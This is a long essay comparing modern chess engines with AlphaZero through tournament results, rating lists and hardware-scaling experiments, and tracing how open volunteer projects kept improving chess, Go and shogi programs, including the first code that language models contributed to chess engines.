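The margin of error for a single match is between about 30 and 55 Elo points, so most of the changes from one match to the next aren't meaningful. Over seasons 18 to 21, Stockfish led Leela by 30 Elo points, give or take 18. Over seasons 26 to 28, it led by 54, give or take 29. The gap has probably widened, but these results alone don't prove it. Leela's best year was 2023, when it had just changed to transformer networks and lost two finals by only four game points each.

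Leela didn't reach the season 29 final. Stockfish scored 35 points in the top division, Reckless 34 and Leela 31, with five other engines behind them, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Leela had qualified for the season 28 final only by winning its last game, against the newcomer Integral, as Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reports.

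These matches measure Stockfish's lead over a Leela that kept improving, so the total gap also includes Leela's own gains. Monroe and colleagues found that a transformer made Leela more than 100 points stronger than its last convolutional network. Adding Stockfish's recent 54-point lead puts it about 160 points above the convolutional Leela, whose network was already about seven times the size of AlphaZero's. This figure has the same weakness as Stockfish's self-tests, because the 100 points come from fast games between two versions of Leela. It still fits an overall gap of 200 to 250 points reasonably well.

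### What unbalanced openings do to the scores

Stockfish won 14 games in the season 20 final and 36 in the season 28 final, but much of that increase comes from the openings. The share of draws in the finals against Leela fell from 72% in seasons 18 to 21 to 47% in seasons 26 to 28. According to *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024), from My TCEC Experience, a blog that analyses the tournament, Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for that final and the engines had almost no freedom to vary them. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), from the same blog, shows that this was also true of the season 27 final. A lopsided opening usually gives each engine one win, which raises both win totals but leaves the lead unchanged.

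Season 22 shows the effect clearly. KomodoDragon, a successor of Komodo, won nine games against Stockfish, but according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points*, Stockfish didn't lose a single opening pair. Stockfish must therefore have won the return game each time, so nine of its 28 wins only cancelled losses, and the other 19 gave it its winning margin.

Unbalanced openings also affect the estimate in a second way. Stockfish and AlphaZero played their longest match from the normal starting position, where frequent draws shrink the Elo lead. AlphaZero's 52-point lead in 2018 and Stockfish's recent 54-point lead over Leela, which came from unbalanced openings, therefore don't represent the same difference in strength. Both methods subtract one kind of point from the other, so their results are rough at best.

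### Leela's wins over Stockfish

Although Stockfish has won twelve titles in a row, Leela sometimes beats it. In January 2023 Leela won TCEC's knockout cup by beating Stockfish 8.5 to 7.5 in the final. Monroe and colleagues report that it also won TCEC's two Swiss events of 2024. In a Swiss event, engines with similar scores meet each other and the highest total wins, so Leela won these by scoring more than Stockfish against the whole field, not by beating it in a match.

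Some of Leela's individual wins also show its strength. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game from Chess.com's championship in which Leela trapped Stockfish's rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. Stockfish had searched hundreds of millions of positions, but it didn't evaluate its own position as worse until several moves later. A later Leela network ranked the pawn move first without any search. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which gave the rook an escape, the network's probability for the move fell from 37% to under 5%.

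After the season 29 superfinal, Uski (2026) pointed out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the division stage, better than Reckless did in the final. Uri Blass replied that the division has too few games to count. Two engines play each other only eight times there, so a level score proves very little. Blass looked instead at the finals Leela had lost since 2020 and found that it had scored at least 41.5 points in each, slightly more than Reckless's 41.

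Stockfish has won every major TCEC event since then. In the spring of 2026 it beat Torch, Chess.com's engine, in the final of an event with shuffled starting positions. It finished ahead of PlentyChess to win the Swiss event that ended in November. That same month it beat a version of Leela with a newer network, BT6, in the cup final, with five wins, four losses and 15 draws. TCEC has not held another superfinal since April.

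### What do the rating lists show?

Independent rating lists would be the natural referee, but AlphaZero isn't on any of them. They also disagree about how far apart today's engines are:

| CCRL list | Stockfish | Reckless | Torch | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess, 15 minutes for 40 moves, April 2026 | 3652 | – | – | 3444 |
| Fischer Random, September 2026 | 4093 | 4101 | 4081 | 4080 |
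| Chess324, September 2026 | 3829 | 3822 | 3805 | – |

The first row comes from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models that play chess. It lists only these two engines. The other two rows come from the update by Banks. In Fischer Random, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, and in Chess324 only the kings and rooks keep their usual places. Both lists had Stockfish 18 because the testers were only beginning to test version 19.

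The absolute numbers can't be compared between rows because the testers fix each list's scale separately, so Stockfish's 440 extra points in the Fischer Random list don't mean it is stronger there. Only differences within a row are meaningful. Stockfish leads Leela by 208 points in the first row and by 13 in the second, while it led by 54 in the recent superfinals. The 13-point lead is well within Leela's margin of error of 21, which is that large because the testers had played only 463 games with it. In the Fischer Random list Leela ran on a cheap modern graphics card with one of its best networks, while in TCEC it runs on far more powerful machines.

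One well-known engine's lead over another can vary by almost 200 points between respectable tests, so nobody can state today's lead over AlphaZero, which is absent from those tests, to within 50. The lists do suggest that Stockfish's lead over its current rivals is small. In Fischer Random, eight engines are within about 33 points of the top. Chessdom noticed the same trend in TCEC season 28, where at least six engines had become plausible finalists.

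### The nearest thing to a direct match

DeepMind did play a version of AlphaZero against a modern Stockfish once, though in conditions very unlike a tournament. In the 2024 experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, an AlphaZero retrained in 2020 played Stockfish 16 along with Leela and DeepMind's own networks. It searched 400 positions per move, about one twelve-thousandth of what the original searched in a minute in 2017. Stockfish played in two modes:

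| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | 2935 ± 23 |
| Leela, 400 positions per move | 2858 ± 20 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2711 ± 18 |
| AlphaZero (2020), 400 positions per move | 2470 ± 16 |

Stockfish finished 465 Elo points above AlphaZero in its normal mode, which corresponds to an expected score of 94%, and 241 points above it in the other mode. The two modes take about the same total time, since a typical position has around 30 legal moves. But Stockfish was 224 points weaker in the second mode because it had to spend as long on terrible moves as on good ones, which removes much of the benefit of alpha-beta search.

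AlphaZero was at a disadvantage in both comparisons. Its 400 positions took about a fifth of Stockfish's time, so with equal time it could have searched about 2,000. But the programs ran on one of Google's chips, which AlphaZero's network uses well and Stockfish hardly uses at all. As with Leela, Ruoss and colleagues give no separate score for AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. The result therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be in a serious match, but it does rule out, at least in fast games, that an AlphaZero-style engine has some special advantage over any Stockfish.

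### Faster machines

All these estimates compare the programs on similar hardware, but hardware has improved as well. In DeepMind's 2018 match, Stockfish searched about 60 million positions per second. Stockfish's developers say version 18 can search more than 500 million on the fastest machines, even though it now has to evaluate a neural network. TCEC also moved to a much stronger machine for season 28.

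*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates how much computing power affects an engine's strength, using games of 30 seconds or less between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. An eightfold increase in computing power, roughly the difference between a good home processor of 2013 and one of 2021, made Stockfish 3 about 189 points stronger. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. The gain from faster hardware would be smaller in longer games, because draws are more common.

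Stockfish 19 on a 2026 tournament machine is ahead of AlphaZero on its four 2018 chips by more than the estimated 200 to 250 Elo. A fair comparison would give AlphaZero modern chips too, and it would recover much of the difference. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero benefited more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. With a large enough hardware advantage, AlphaZero could no doubt still win.

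### Could AlphaZero still be ahead?

AlphaZero would be level with Stockfish 19 only if about 90% of Stockfish's stated gains since version 8 did not carry over to games against it. If AlphaZero's lead is taken as the 100 points of 2017, the share falls to 80%. On the CCRL rating list, about 40% of the stated gains have not shown up. The share could be larger against AlphaZero, given DeepMind's January 2018 test, but that test covered only the first year of progress, before Stockfish had a neural network.

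There is a stronger argument that doesn't rely on these sums. Leela plays in the same way as AlphaZero, and in the DeepMind experiment it was 388 points stronger than the retrained AlphaZero when both searched 400 positions. Stockfish has beaten Leela in all ten of their superfinals from season 18 onwards. Stockfish could still be weaker than AlphaZero only if AlphaZero had some advantage against it that Leela, a stronger engine of the same kind, lacks. This is possible, since A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, but nothing in the results suggests it. Stockfish is therefore now stronger than AlphaZero on comparable hardware, and Leela is too, by a more direct comparison.

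The gap would be fairly easy to measure. Leela's early networks are public, and several have AlphaZero's size and design. Anyone with a good graphics card could play one of them against Stockfish 19 from paired openings, at several thinking times, and get a much more reliable figure than 200 to 250. Nobody seems to have published such a match.

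## Was it open development, computing power or effort that made the difference?

Years of continued effort explain most of the lead that Stockfish and Leela have over AlphaZero, and volunteers sustained that effort through open development. Faster tournament computers explain little of the lead, because today's engines are also ahead on equal hardware. Open development did not guarantee success. Closed engines beat Stockfish in four TCEC superfinals between 2013 and 2015, and a closed engine is among its closest rivals today. Language models have begun to write chess code, but only years after Stockfish and Leela had passed AlphaZero.

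### Better computers or better programs?

A faster computer lets an engine search more positions, and a better program makes better use of each one. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, separated these effects by running Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero, with less and less computing power. It still reached Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 using a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

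Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the experiment more carefully. Stockfish 8 started with 17.5 million positions per move, which corresponds to a rating of 3302 on the CCRL list. Hippke then halved the number twelve times, playing each version against the next slower one. In this selection from the results, each row has a sixteenth of the positions of the row above:

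| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Hardware therefore mattered far more when computers were slow than it does now. Single steps in the experiment are unreliable, because Hippke played only 100 games for each of the faster ones, and one halving lowered the rating by 108 points while the next lowered it by 67. The ratings also come from games between copies of the same engine. But the losses grow so steeply as hardware slows that neither problem changes the conclusion.

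This time Hippke took Stockfish's speed on old processors from benchmark results others had posted online, instead of inferring it from general speed ratings. This moved his estimate of when an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Real PC engines reached that level around 2006, so the better program made up for about ten years of hardware progress.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a complication. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, noted that programmers design engines for the computers they have. A new engine may beat an old one partly because it makes better use of a fast machine, and this advantage would shrink on a slow one. Christiano proposed two measurements and offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment:

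- Run the old engine on its own old computer, and find how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on a new computer, and find how much computing power the old engine needs to compete.

Suppose the new engine could beat the old one with a hundredth of the old machine's power, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new machine's power to keep up. Better software would then account for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger computers for another 100.

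Hippke made the second measurement, using two versions of Stockfish, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Version 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match version 13, which is five doublings. Home processors became eight times as fast over the same years, which is three doublings, so better software contributed five of the eight.

Hippke also calculated the split in Elo points. The faster processor added 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap on the CCRL list but only 30% of the larger gap in self-tests. The CCRL figure fits the rest of the experiment better, because five doublings, a factor of 32, were enough to close the whole gap, and if three doublings are worth 189 points, five are worth about 315. The factor of 32 still includes whatever Stockfish 13 gained by adapting to faster machines.

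A more extreme test came in November 2026. For *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026), Carlini adapted Stockfish to a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a 1995 processor, with 64 MB of memory. Carlini estimates its rating at 3300, plus or minus 87, in games at classical speed. Kasparov's rating was just under 2800, and a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%. PurePC's *IBM wydał miliony na Deep Blue* (2026), a Polish report on the experiment, identifies the engine as Stockfish 17, gives a lower rating of 3180 and attributes 720 points of progress to better algorithms. Another Polish outlet, GRYOnline.pl, reports that the modern engine on the old PC also beat an older engine on a modern PC.

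Nobody could have built Stockfish 17 in 1995, though, because it depends on a neural network that learned from billions of positions, and producing those took modern graphics cards. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out knowledge of this kind, or at least to measure its effect, because it lets the old machine benefit from modern computing power. Hippke's tests with Stockfish 8 are less affected by this because that program's evaluation was hand-written, although its developers had tuned it with many millions of test games.

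Engines like AlphaZero depend more on hardware than Stockfish does. Hippke estimated that Leela needs about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s computer, and that it falls further behind on slower machines. Fast chips for neural networks made AlphaZero possible in 2017, but they don't explain why other engines overtook it, because later engines could use the same chips and Stockfish didn't use them during games.

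### How much strength does extra effort buy?

Stockfish's public records make it possible to estimate what research effort is worth. Three researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, did this in a 2024 paper. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied an equation that economists use for technological progress:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the engine's efficiency, which doubles if a new version can play as well as the old one with half the computing power. The left side is A's growth rate as a proportion of its current size. I is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder progress gets as the engine improves.

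The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort keeps growing steadily, every doubling of effort eventually leads to r doublings of efficiency.

For effort, Erdil and colleagues took the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day. For efficiency, they converted Stockfish's measured Elo gains into computing power, using the developers' own data on how much strength extra speed brings. On this scale, about 99 points count as one doubling. With 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024, they obtained these values:

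| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice as many tests speed up progress by 31% |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | After each doubling of efficiency, the same effort brings 28% slower progress |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Each doubling of effort eventually brings about 82 Elo points |

These values imply strongly diminishing returns. After gaining 99 points, the project would need about 2.3 times as many tests per day (2^(β/λ)) to keep improving at the same rate.

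The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much Stockfish would have improved if volunteers had never expanded their testing. According to Erdil and colleagues, the number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55% a year. Over eleven years, the number of tests per day therefore grew about tenfold. Ten to the power of 0.392 is only about 2.5, so even at the end the extra tests sped up progress by a factor of about 2.5. Solving the equation with the number of tests held at its starting level gives about four-fifths of Stockfish's modelled Elo gain. The calculation assumes smooth growth and ignores jumps such as the addition of a neural network in 2020.

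By this estimate, keeping the work going for eleven years mattered much more than expanding it. With no effort, the equation predicts no progress, which is roughly what happened to AlphaZero as a chess engine after DeepMind moved on.

The estimate of r has a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.1. Whether r is above 1 matters to Epoch AI because of what it would mean if AI systems did all the research on making AI more efficient. With r above 1, each improvement would produce enough extra research to make progress accelerate, while with r below 1, progress would slow down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the chess result weak evidence against acceleration, if AI research is anything like improving a chess engine.

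There are reasons to be cautious about the number. A count of tests leaves out much of the effort behind Stockfish, including the work of the shogi programmers who invented its type of neural network and the Leela volunteers who produced much of its training data. Erdil and colleagues discuss this problem for research in general but offer no solution. They also admit that cause and effect may run in both directions. Contributors may submit more tests when they see promising ideas, so a rise in testing may partly be a result of expected progress.

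The conversion from Elo to computing power may matter even more. If a doubling of computing power were worth 70 points instead of 99, the figure that chess programmers often quote, the same Elo gains would count as more doublings of efficiency. By the formula, r would rise to

0.825 × 99 / 70 ≈ 1.17

which is above the threshold. In Hippke's experiment, a doubling at the highest speeds was worth only 14 to 35 points, which would push r higher still. The chess data therefore can't settle on which side of 1 the true value lies.

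The estimate also depends on the method. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives 55/23, or about 2.4, almost three times the main estimate. This method works only once the two growth rates have settled into a steady relationship, which hadn't happened with Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues found that extra tests speed up progress, as a statistical test rejected the opposite (p = 0.004). But when they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, its predictions for the rest were only slightly better than those of a model in which effort made no difference.

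### Could a closed project have done the same?

The best argument for openness is that Stockfish and Leela grew out of work that anyone could reuse. Stockfish began as a copy of Glaurung. Noda could build a shogi programmer's neural network into Stockfish without a company's permission, and Stockfish's developers could train later networks on Leela's data. Gary Linscott worked on both projects and started Fishtest. Openness also brought in computing power, because volunteers could run every experimental version on their own machines.

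But Stockfish had public code and Fishtest in 2013 and still lost four of its five TCEC superfinals from then to the end of 2015. It lost one to Houdini in 2013 and three to Komodo, both closed commercial engines. Its only win came in 2014. So small teams with private code could compete with a large public project for several years.

Openness may still have helped despite these results, because the closed teams benefited from it too. The Komodo and Houdini teams could read Stockfish's code and see which ideas had passed its tests, while keeping their own discoveries private. Houdini 6 was the last closed engine to win a TCEC season, in December 2017, the month DeepMind announced AlphaZero, and it turned out to contain Stockfish's code. Stockfish or Leela has won every season since.

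Chess.com's Torch is the best current example of a strong closed engine. It is within 25 points of Stockfish on two CCRL lists, so a company that keeps its code private can get very close to the top, though Torch could build on the ideas published by open engines. Reckless, which reached the 2026 superfinal, is an open engine whose source code is published by Arseniy Surkov.

Openness probably made the biggest difference when the original developers stopped. New maintainers took over Stockfish after Marco Costalba resigned, and today none of its three founders runs the project. When DeepMind lost interest in improving AlphaZero's chess, nobody else had the program or its network. A closed engine can improve just as fast as an open one, but only while its owner keeps paying for the work.

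### Fat Fritz 2 and the limits of the licence

Openness also allows a company to sell the volunteers' work. In early 2021 the German company ChessBase was selling the engine Fat Fritz 2. The Stockfish and Leela teams claimed that it was Stockfish with minimal changes and that ChessBase had falsely advertised its strength, according to Chess.com's *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*. Lichess' *Fat Fritz is not the Only Ripoff* described Fat Fritz 2 and its predecessor, Fat Fritz 1, as lightly edited copies of Stockfish and Leela.

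Selling a copy of Stockfish is legal under its licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). But the seller has to provide the source code, tell customers about their rights and let them pass the program on without paying royalties, as Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon* explains. ChessBase gave its customers neither the licence text nor the source code. Stockfish's developers found the same violation in Houdini 6, which ChessBase also sold and had for years presented as an original program.

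The developers first responded by releasing Stockfish 13 on 19 February 2021, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They then terminated ChessBase's licence. When ChessBase went on selling the programs, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet sued it in Munich that July. At a hearing a year later, the judge confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence, but asked both sides to try to reach a settlement, as German law requires.

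They settled on 7 November 2022. In the order by Landgericht München I (2022), the Munich court, both parties agree that Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6 had not met the obligations of the GPL. Stockfish's developers listed the other terms:

- ChessBase would stop selling products that contained Stockfish code, and would get its licence back after a year.
- It would appoint an employee to oversee compliance with free-software licences, and would list its products with open-source components on a website.
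- It would credit Stockfish, and publish any neural networks it offered for use with Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible licence.

The developers asked for no damages, but the ban still had a commercial cost because ChessBase was about to release ChessBase 17, the new version of its main program, for the holiday season. Lichess concluded that the company would have to sell it without the strongest engine available. FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022), a report by an organisation that promotes free software, noted that the case was among the first lawsuits over the permanent termination of one party's free-software licence.

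There is no sign that the dispute made Stockfish stronger or weaker. It matters to the project because a company can build a business on the volunteers' work but can't lawfully sell an improved version while hiding the improvements. If a company found something useful, the volunteers could add it to Stockfish.

### Code written by language models

In July 2025, Srdja Matovic argued in the forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that a language model could not yet contribute to Stockfish. It would have to understand the engine, propose an idea, test it over thousands of games and learn from the result, and no existing system linked these steps. Most of a contributor's work, however, is proposing small changes and waiting for test results, which looks like a task that AI could take over.

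Jost Triller, another chess programmer, replied the same day that such a system was in development. A language model wrote the patches (proposed changes to the code), and a set of scripts submitted them to a testing system called OpenBench. Triller then sent the successful ones to Fishtest by hand. Of roughly 500 patches, a few had passed Fishtest's short test, but none had passed the long one.

On 6 August, Triller reported that one patch had passed the long test too. The patched version won 82,891 of 321,012 games, lost 81,995 and drew 156,126, a gain of about 1 Elo point with a margin of error of about 0.6. The test ran for around 50 hours while Fishtest was also testing other changes. Triller proposed merging the patch into Stockfish's official code in pull request 6210.

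The patch is unlikely to have passed by luck, because a useless change has about a 1% chance of passing the long test and only a handful of Triller's patches reached it. But a change that gains one point has only about a 9% chance of passing both of Fishtest's tests, so some of the rejected patches may also have been small improvements.

One success in about 500 attempts is a poor rate, and Triller said that human contributors do better. He added that people also work by trial and error, and that some of the model's patches and the reasoning behind them were quite sensible. Matching the gain of a single Stockfish release would take dozens of patches like the successful one.

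By 2026, AI could write a whole engine. In June, *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) presented an engine built in about a week, with all of its code written by Anthropic's model Claude. Sable combines alpha-beta search with a neural network of Stockfish's type. The network has about 400,000 weights, compared with more than 10 million in Stockfish's first one. Hogarth trained it on a home computer with an RTX 3070 graphics card, using only games that Sable had played against itself. Training took four rounds, and in each round the latest network evaluated the positions used to train the next.

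Hogarth estimates Sable's strength at about 3200 on CCRL's list for fast games, based on 640 games against versions of two engines already on the list. The separate estimates range from 3150 to 3260. That is far above any human player but far below the top engines, such as Stockfish 14, which was rated 3745 on the same list in 2021. With that gap, Stockfish's expected score against Sable is about 96%.

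When Uri Blass asked who had chosen the techniques, Hogarth answered that Claude had suggested most of them, including the type of network and search methods such as null-move pruning. Hogarth set the goals, ran the training and tests, and decided which results were real gains. All these techniques were already public, and Claude had presumably learned them from published code and discussions. Sable therefore shows how quickly AI can now assemble what chess programmers already know, but not that it can find ideas that would improve the best engines.

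Other programmers reacted coolly. Conor Anstey wrote that "computer chess is doomed". Triller called Sable an interesting experiment, but suggested that rating lists give preference to another engine of the same name, which a person had been writing for several weeks.

In the same thread, Colin Jenkins described an experiment that compares AI models. Each model gets the strongest engine so far and some testing tools, and has to produce a stronger engine. Grok 4.3 ignored the tools, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own SPRT, the statistical test that Fishtest uses, before submitting its engine. Jenkins said the results were "nothing remarkable yet", but planned to keep running new models until they stopped improving the engine.

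## Who kept improving the programs behind other famous results?

Outsiders kept improving Go and shogi programs, much as they did in chess. Both games now have public programs that are probably stronger than AlphaZero was, and volunteers and small teams are still working on them. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat professionals at Dota 2, but no public project seems to have kept improving on either program to the same degree. Nobody kept developing IBM's Deep Blue, but chess programmers surpassed it with programs of their own.

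### Deep Blue

The work that led to Deep Blue began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and later moved to IBM. Garry Kasparov beat the machine 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. IBM declined a third match and retired the machine.

Much of Deep Blue's strength came from its 480 special chips, so the description that its builders published in 2002 was of limited use to anyone with a PC. Companies and hobbyists had been writing chess programs for PCs since long before Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, and these programs ran faster on each new generation of processors. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program sold by ChessBase, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a PC with two processors. It searched about 8 million positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

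Deep Fritz never played Deep Blue, so this comparison is as indirect as those with AlphaZero. Still, nine years after Deep Blue's win, Deep Fritz beat a world champion while searching at a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, and its programmers had not copied IBM's design.

### Go after AlphaGo

DeepMind's first AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), attempts to copy it failed at first because it had started by learning from hundreds of thousands of games between strong players, and outsiders found it hard to get that many. This can't be the whole explanation, since Facebook's Go program Darkforest was already learning from existing games in 2016. But the timing fits the paper's explanation. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which needed only the rules, and Gian-Carlo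 Pascutto released the first version of Leela Zero a week later.

Facebook followed with ELF OpenGo, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero's method. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it beat professional players after training for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* gives its score against top players as 20–0. The Chinese company Tencent also released the code of PhoenixGo, which had won a 2018 competition for Go programs.

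Facebook also released ELF's trained networks, which DeepMind had not done with its own. Volunteers could therefore train Leela Zero on games played by ELF's networks, which probably helped it improve faster.

One person, David Wu, created the most successful successor, KataGo. He released it in February 2019, using computers provided by the trading firm Jane Street. He had already written a program that beat the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers.

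### How KataGo saved computation

KataGo learns by self-play as AlphaZero does, but with far less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares its main training run with ELF's, which used the same type of graphics chip:

ELF: 2,000 chips × about 13.5 days ≈ 74 chip-years
KataGo: 27 chips × 19 days ≈ 1.4 chip-years

ELF OpenGo used about 50 times as much computation in training as KataGo. David Wu, KataGo's creator, got a similar figure by counting the positions each project's networks had evaluated during self-play and weighting them by network size. KataGo also ended up stronger. In three 400-game matches against ELF's final network, it won 239, 246 and 254 games, which put it ahead by 69, 81 and 96 Elo, with a margin of error of about 36.

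To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained KataGo again for about two days at a time, each time leaving out one technique. The speed-up in this table is how many times longer the program needed to reach the same strength without it:

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mixing deep and shallow searches in self-play | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try neglected moves, but leaving the failures out of the policy's training targets | 1.25 |
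| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as which stones are close to capture, and two small shortcuts at the end of the game | 1.55 |

The first technique answers the question that a forum member asked about AlphaZero in 2018, why it used 800 searches for every move. The value benefits from many games, even slightly worse ones, because each game has only one result to learn from, while the policy needs deep searches to imitate. In KataGo's first two days, a random quarter of the moves got 600 searches and the rest got 100:

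0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 searches per move on average

With the computation needed for one game at 600 searches per move, KataGo could play 2.7 games. Together, these games still had two-thirds as many deeply searched positions as the single game, and KataGo recorded only those positions for training.

Predicting who owns each point helped the most. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. The ownership of all 361 points shows where the prediction was wrong, so training can correct that part. This technique and the Go-specific inputs don't transfer directly to other games, but the first four techniques do. Together those four account for a factor of about 3.6, and the two Go techniques account for another factor of 2.6.

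The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu thinks that the short test runs underestimate several techniques, which were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and that engineering explains some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it three times. By Wu's measure, the first network needed only a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as the last. Wu did not have the thousands of chips needed to repeat the ELF or AlphaZero runs for a precise comparison, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed to the factor of 50.

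### KataGo today

In 2020 Wu ran KataGo's training for longer. According to the project page, the new run lasted about five months and finished more than 700 Elo points ahead of the earlier one, whereas DeepMind's longer chess run made no reported difference against Stockfish 8. Improvements can add more Elo in Go than in chess. Go has almost no draws under the usual rules, and KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points, compared with 14 to 35 for Stockfish 8 at its highest speeds. Testing a program against related versions usually exaggerates gains, which probably accounts for part of the 700 points.

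By 2022 KataGo was the strongest public Go program, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its networks had by then been trained for more than 15,000 chip-days (about 41 chip-years), still less than ELF's single run. The study's researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. They chose KataGo partly because they could build on its public code and networks, which nobody could have done with AlphaGo Zero.

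KataGo never played AlphaGo Zero either. In 2020 Wu thought KataGo was probably stronger, and it has improved a great deal since.

Volunteers took over KataGo's self-play in November 2020. Six years later, its training site listed 1,520 contributors and 106 million games. But few people contribute at any one time. In one week of November 2026, 62 people supplied about 408,000 games, and one of them supplied 38%. The firm ZhiziGo also supported a contributor who trained two strong networks, which the site announced early in 2026.

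In August 2026 KataGo's volunteers began playing their training games with transformers, four years after Leela's first transformer. The developers reported in September that training was fast, but that problems they were still trying to fix were probably making the new networks weaker than they should be.

### Did shogi programs catch up with AlphaZero?

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of shogi against Elmo, that year's computer champion. AlphaZero won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 Elo. Shogi programmers objected much as Stockfish's developers had, saying that Elmo had too little memory and unsuitable settings, and that stronger programs already existed. For the 2018 Science paper, DeepMind ran a new match with a 32 GB hash, and AlphaZero still scored 91.2%.

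On 7 December 2017, two days after the preprint came out, Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, predicted that Elmo and other shogi programs would catch up within one to two years. Isozaki had looked at AlphaZero's training curve, which flattened at most 100 to 200 rating points above Elmo. The match result implies a much larger gap, but the two aren't directly comparable because DeepMind measured the curve at one second per move and played the match at one minute per move.

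The prediction was roughly right. In March 2020 Larry Kaufman of Komodo wrote in the forum thread *The Stockfish of shogi* that a program combining two components, orqha and dolphin, ran without a graphics chip and beat Elmo by about the same margin as AlphaZero had. The program used NNUE, the kind of neural network that Stockfish was about to adopt from shogi.

This is weak evidence, because it compares two programs only through a third, Elmo, under different conditions. Another participant, Adam Hirst, pointed out that dolphin's rating of 4393 on one list was almost the same as AlphaZero's, which Hirst had read off a chart as about 4400. But a third participant found AlphaZero listed at 4666 in the data for DeepMind's MuZero paper. Rating lists use different scales, so neither AlphaZero figure shows which program was stronger.

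The AobaZero project is a better comparison. Hoki (2024), in *将棋人工知能に関するディープマインド社の大規模実験とその知識獲得過程の検証*, describes how the project repeated DeepMind's shogi experiment on consumer graphics cards. At first, the researchers could generate about 10,000 self-play games a day on around 32 cards. They estimated that a run like AlphaZero's needs about ten million games, which would have taken 1,000 days. They then wrote faster code for newer cards that cost about 150,000 yen each, and the resulting program reached a strength comparable to AlphaZero's. They also published the code. KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, lists the project's total budget as 4.29 million yen, enough to buy about 28 of those cards.

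AobaZero later entered the World Computer Shogi Championship, the main annual tournament. *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* (Takizawa, 2024) reports that it finished 12th of 28 in the second preliminary round and missed the final. If AobaZero was about as strong as AlphaZero, several shogi programs had passed AlphaZero by 2024. Its exact place means little, because each program played only nine games in that round and entrants bring their own hardware.

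No project leads shogi as Stockfish leads chess. Six programs won the eight championships from 2017 to 2024, counting an online event in 2020. Elmo won again in 2021, four years after losing to AlphaZero. The 2022 and 2023 winner, dlshogi, uses a deep network and MCTS as AlphaZero did, but the 2024 winner used NNUE. Among the 45 teams in 2024, a 16-year-old's program came fourth, and one by the professional player Hiroki Taniai came eighth.

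Small teams can compete partly because NNUE takes little computing power to train. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it has fewer parameters than the older type of shogi evaluation and so should need less training.

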